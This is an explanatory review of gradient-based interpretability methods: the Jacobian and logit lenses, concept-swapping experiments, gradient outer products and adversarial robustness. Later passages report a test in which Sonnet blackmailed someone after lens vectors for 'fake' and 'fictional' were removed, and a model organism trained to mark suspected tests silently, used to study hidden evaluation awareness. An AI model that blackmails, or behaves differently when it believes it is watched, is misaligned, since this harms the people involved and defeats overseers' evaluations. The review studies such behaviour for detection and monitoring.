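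Each token also has a lens vector, its row in W·J. A small step in this direction at the chosen layer raises the token's score the most, on average. For example, suppose the output layer takes the first of two numbers as the score for "leg" and the second as the score for "spider", and the layers between the chosen layer and the output layer swap the two numbers. An activation of (3, 1) at the chosen layer then becomes (1, 3), so the lens ranks "spider" first. The lens vector for "spider" at the chosen layer is (1, 0), although the output layer's vector for "spider" is (0, 1).

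Any activation, even a meaningless one, produces a ranking of tokens, so a list of readable words is weak evidence that the activation carries information about a concept. The evidence is stronger if changing the activation along a word's lens vector changes the model's answer in the way the word suggests.

### Swapping and removing concepts

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the activation along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered 6.

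On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

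A general concept should also work across different tasks. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Failures were most common where the original concept's lens vector was weakly active.

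Researchers built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, to test whether the lens vectors matter more than other directions. They then split each concept vector into a combination of a few lens vectors and a remainder. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other used prompts with an unstated intermediate step.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top 5 words | New answer in first place |
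|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part made of lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part made of lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The first result partly follows from how lens vectors are defined, as the directions that change which words the model produces. The second is better evidence because the model never writes the intermediate word.

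A word in the lens readout doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language and changed the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As with probes in the first section, the evidence of influence comes from the swap.

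The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

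### What the Jacobian adds

The logit lens leaves J out and applies the unembedding matrix directly to an activation. It works if a middle layer stores "spider" in the same direction as the output layer, but fails if later layers rotate that direction, as in the example with two numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts, where each prompt required a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher on all six sets. Its advantage was modest for questions with an intermediate step and for word associations, but substantial for arithmetic, poetry, foreign languages and typing errors. For a question about a planet's colour, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but produced fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones.

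On the questions with an intermediate step, removing the concept's Jacobian lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit lens vector. Averaging over only ten texts was enough to build a Jacobian lens that beat the logit lens. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful, and it finds much of the same content in later layers.

Both lenses produce mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the concepts are there but the averaged Jacobian doesn't reveal them.

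The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. For longer words, the researchers tried a different method that averages activations from passages where the word comes next. Swapping the resulting vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But this method doesn't use gradients, researchers must choose the words in advance, and its readouts sometimes show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

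Even with single-token concepts, the lens gives an unstructured list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the spider.

### When an average slope equals a fitted line

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why averaging local slopes (Jacobians) can usefully describe a whole range of activations. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map.

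For a single activation x with mean μ and variance s², the proof takes one integration by parts. The normal density p satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)·p(x)/s². Therefore

average of f′(x) = ∫ f′(x)·p(x) dx = −∫ f(x)·p′(x) dx = Cov(f(x), x) / s²

which is the slope of a least-squares line. For f(x) = x³ and a standard normal x, both slopes are 3. If x is instead always 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best line has a slope of 1. The two can therefore be far apart when activations are not normally distributed.

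In tests on the language model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-normal activations are both smaller in layers closer to the output. They use this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. The explanation is plausible, but their formula for the total error adds an error in the output to a difference between two slopes, which has different units, so the reported agreement with measured errors is hard to interpret. The lens might also fail in early layers because they contain few nameable concepts, regardless of the errors.

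The theorem assumes that the output depends only on the activation in question, but in a transformer it also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose the output is x + 2c, where x is the activation in question and c is an activation elsewhere that usually equals x. A line fitted to the data has a slope of 3, but the Jacobian measures the effect of changing x alone, which is 1. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from an activation, so it can use any correlation between the two, including correlations that don't come from the activation's effect on the output. This may help explain why it tends to show the final answer too early.

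Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians being averaged. Many of these pairs link a token to the next few outputs, while others involve positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, however, the number fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. They describe this work as unfinished.

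Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise two other attempts to explain or improve the lens. Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts, as we would expect from an average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort activations into eight clusters, average the Jacobians within each, and combine the averages using weights chosen so that the lens shows the correct intermediate concept on a set of labelled questions. They also replace the ordinary backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation. Their J++-lens reads out concepts better, but because it depends on labelled questions, it needs testing on different tasks.

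### Tests by other researchers

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used lens vectors to correct false answers from Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They studied 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood from the prompt even though the lens showed the right answer inside the model. Removing the lens vector for the false word restored the right answer in 11 of these cases. Removing a random direction or the vector for an unrelated word did not restore it in any case.

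The researchers also trained a probe that distinguished true from false statements with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction restored no answers. This supports the view that the lens finds directions the model uses. However, the researchers report the same success with plain unembedding directions, so the result doesn't show that the Jacobian is needed.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether different models arrange their lens vectors in the same way. They compared the similarities among 1,456 words in 23 language models, using a score that is 1 if two models have the same pattern of similarities and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. For models from different families, the average score was 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding matrices alone gave 0.64, so most of the agreement doesn't come from the Jacobians.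 At the first layer the score was 0.50, which is consistent with the noisy readouts there.

Lens vectors from one model can also work in another after a rotation. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between the lens vectors of a text-only Llama model and those of Qwen3-VL, which also processes images. They left the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" out of the fit. They then rotated the difference between Llama's vectors for these two words and added it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen's answer was then "elephant". This result would be unlikely if the direction reflected only features peculiar to one model.

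The lens has been less successful as a detector. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet would blackmail someone and saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readouts. After they removed the vectors for these words, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They chose the words from readouts for the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fixed list would work on other prompts.

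*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to an answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning, and then scoring earlier activations by how much probability the lens gave to words about evaluation. The table shows the AUC, the probability that an answer with the sign scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

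| Prompts | Anthropic's word list | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's list, the lens was barely better than guessing. With the extended list, whose score subtracts words about ordinary use, it scored 0.717, higher than the best linear probe's median of 0.661. But 0.717 is the best result from 22 ways of scoring at 11 positions, so it probably overstates how well the lens would do on new data. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a high score there may reflect the format of the question.

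The sign is also an imperfect label because it mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question, not suspicions about the user's intentions. A low AUC could therefore mean that the lens misses the concept, that the words don't match the concept, or that the sign tracks something slightly different.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the Jacobian lens on a network with random weights. It would be useful because the unembedding matrix can turn any vector into a list of words. If only the middle layers were randomized, the residual stream would still carry the input tokens forward, and some related words might appear in the readout. The logit lens and random directions are useful comparisons, but they don't show how much of a plausible readout would remain without the trained layers.

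### Averaging outer products

An average gradient misses any direction whose effect changes sign. In the example with the activations a and b, the average of (2, 3) and (2, −3) leaves out b, although b has the larger effect in every context. The average gradient outer product avoids this by multiplying each gradient g by itself before averaging:

M = average of g·gᵀ

Here g·gᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in g. For the two gradients, the tables are [4 6; 6 9] and [4 −6; −6 9], with a semicolon between rows. Their average is [4 0; 0 9], so b now counts for more than a.

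The function f = x1² shows the difference when x1 and x2 are independent standard normal inputs. Its gradient is (2·x1, 0), which averages to zero because x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero. The average gradient therefore does not show that f depends on x1. But the average of (2·x1)² is 4, so M = [4 0; 0 0]. The top eigenvector of M, the direction with the largest effect, is (1, 0), which points along x1.

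For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average of (g·v)². TCAV, which counts how often g·v is positive, would give x1 a score of 0.5 here, suggesting no consistent effect. But squaring removes the sign, so M can't show whether moving along a direction raises or lowers the output.

In *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) claim that M also describes what the layers of a trained network have learned. If W is now a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. They propose that WᵀW is roughly proportional to M, or to a power of M, when M is computed from gradients with respect to that input. They report a close match in several kinds of trained network, including transformers.

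This can't be true of every network. The toy network from the first section, which adds i, j and k, has three hidden units but uses only one of them for its output. Its gradient is always (1, 1, 1), so every entry of M is 1. But WᵀW also includes the weights of the two unused units, so it equals [2 2 1; 2 2 1; 1 1 2]. Training could remove the mismatch, because an unused unit gets no signal to keep its weights, and many training methods steadily shrink weights that aren't needed. The match therefore depends on training and doesn't follow from the definition of M alone.

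M gives a direction but doesn't identify the concept it represents. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use labelled examples to connect a direction to a concept. They collect prompts with and without the concept, record a language model's activations, and train a separate predictor to tell the two groups apart. The predictor is a recursive feature machine, which bases its predictions on the similarity between examples and repeatedly uses M to adjust how much each direction counts. They use the top eigenvector of M as the concept vector.

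They report that adding such vectors to a model's activations steers it on hundreds of concepts, and that vectors found in one human language also work in others. Monitors built from the vectors detected false or toxic content more accurately than models that judged the text directly.

The gradients here come from the predictor, not the language model, so the vector shows where the activations contain information about the label, as a probe does. Steering tests whether the vector influences the language model's output. As with TCAV, the vector can also reflect anything else the examples have in common.

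### Networks with smoother gradients

The gradients of an ordinary image classifier often look like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network tend to show the outlines of objects. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes this difference and gives a simple model that helps to explain it.

Suppose one strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the mean of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses this mean is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will favour it.

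If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95% accuracy. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong feature, which concentrates the gradient on one input instead of spreading it over 10,000.

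The gradients of the ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers are both correct. The ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise because that classifier relies on thousands of weak features. Adversarial training gives us a different network to explain, which may be less accurate on unaltered images.

The same reasoning may explain why gradients stopped highlighting the null block in BlockMNIST after adversarial training. Sensitivity to that block does not help classification and gives an attacker another way to change the output.

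In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue for a more general explanation, that gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes that never occur in real images than to changes that do. In the earlier example of two pixels that are equal in every real image, the functions x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 all fit the data. But (x1 + x2)/2 is the only linear function that fits the data and also gives the same output when one pixel rises and the other falls by the same amount. Its gradient, (0.5, 0.5), points in the direction in which real images vary, with both pixels changing equally.

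Robustness can make a gradient less arbitrary, but too much of it makes a network insensitive to some input changes that matter to the class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish networks with too little robustness, a suitable amount and too much.

A gradient's resemblance to a real object is not good evidence that it shows why the network chose a class. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5) because of how the pixels vary in the data, and it would look just as natural if the network were using the wrong feature. If all the huskies in the training images stand in snow, adding snow is also a realistic change to a picture, and a robust network may rely on snow to recognize huskies.

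The better evidence comes from tests that don't depend on how a gradient map looks. In the retraining and BlockMNIST experiments by Shah and colleagues, for example, adversarial training made gradients a better guide to the useful pixels. These results support using gradients to find important pixels in robust networks, but they don't justify using a robust network's map to explain an ordinary network, even if the two give the same answer.
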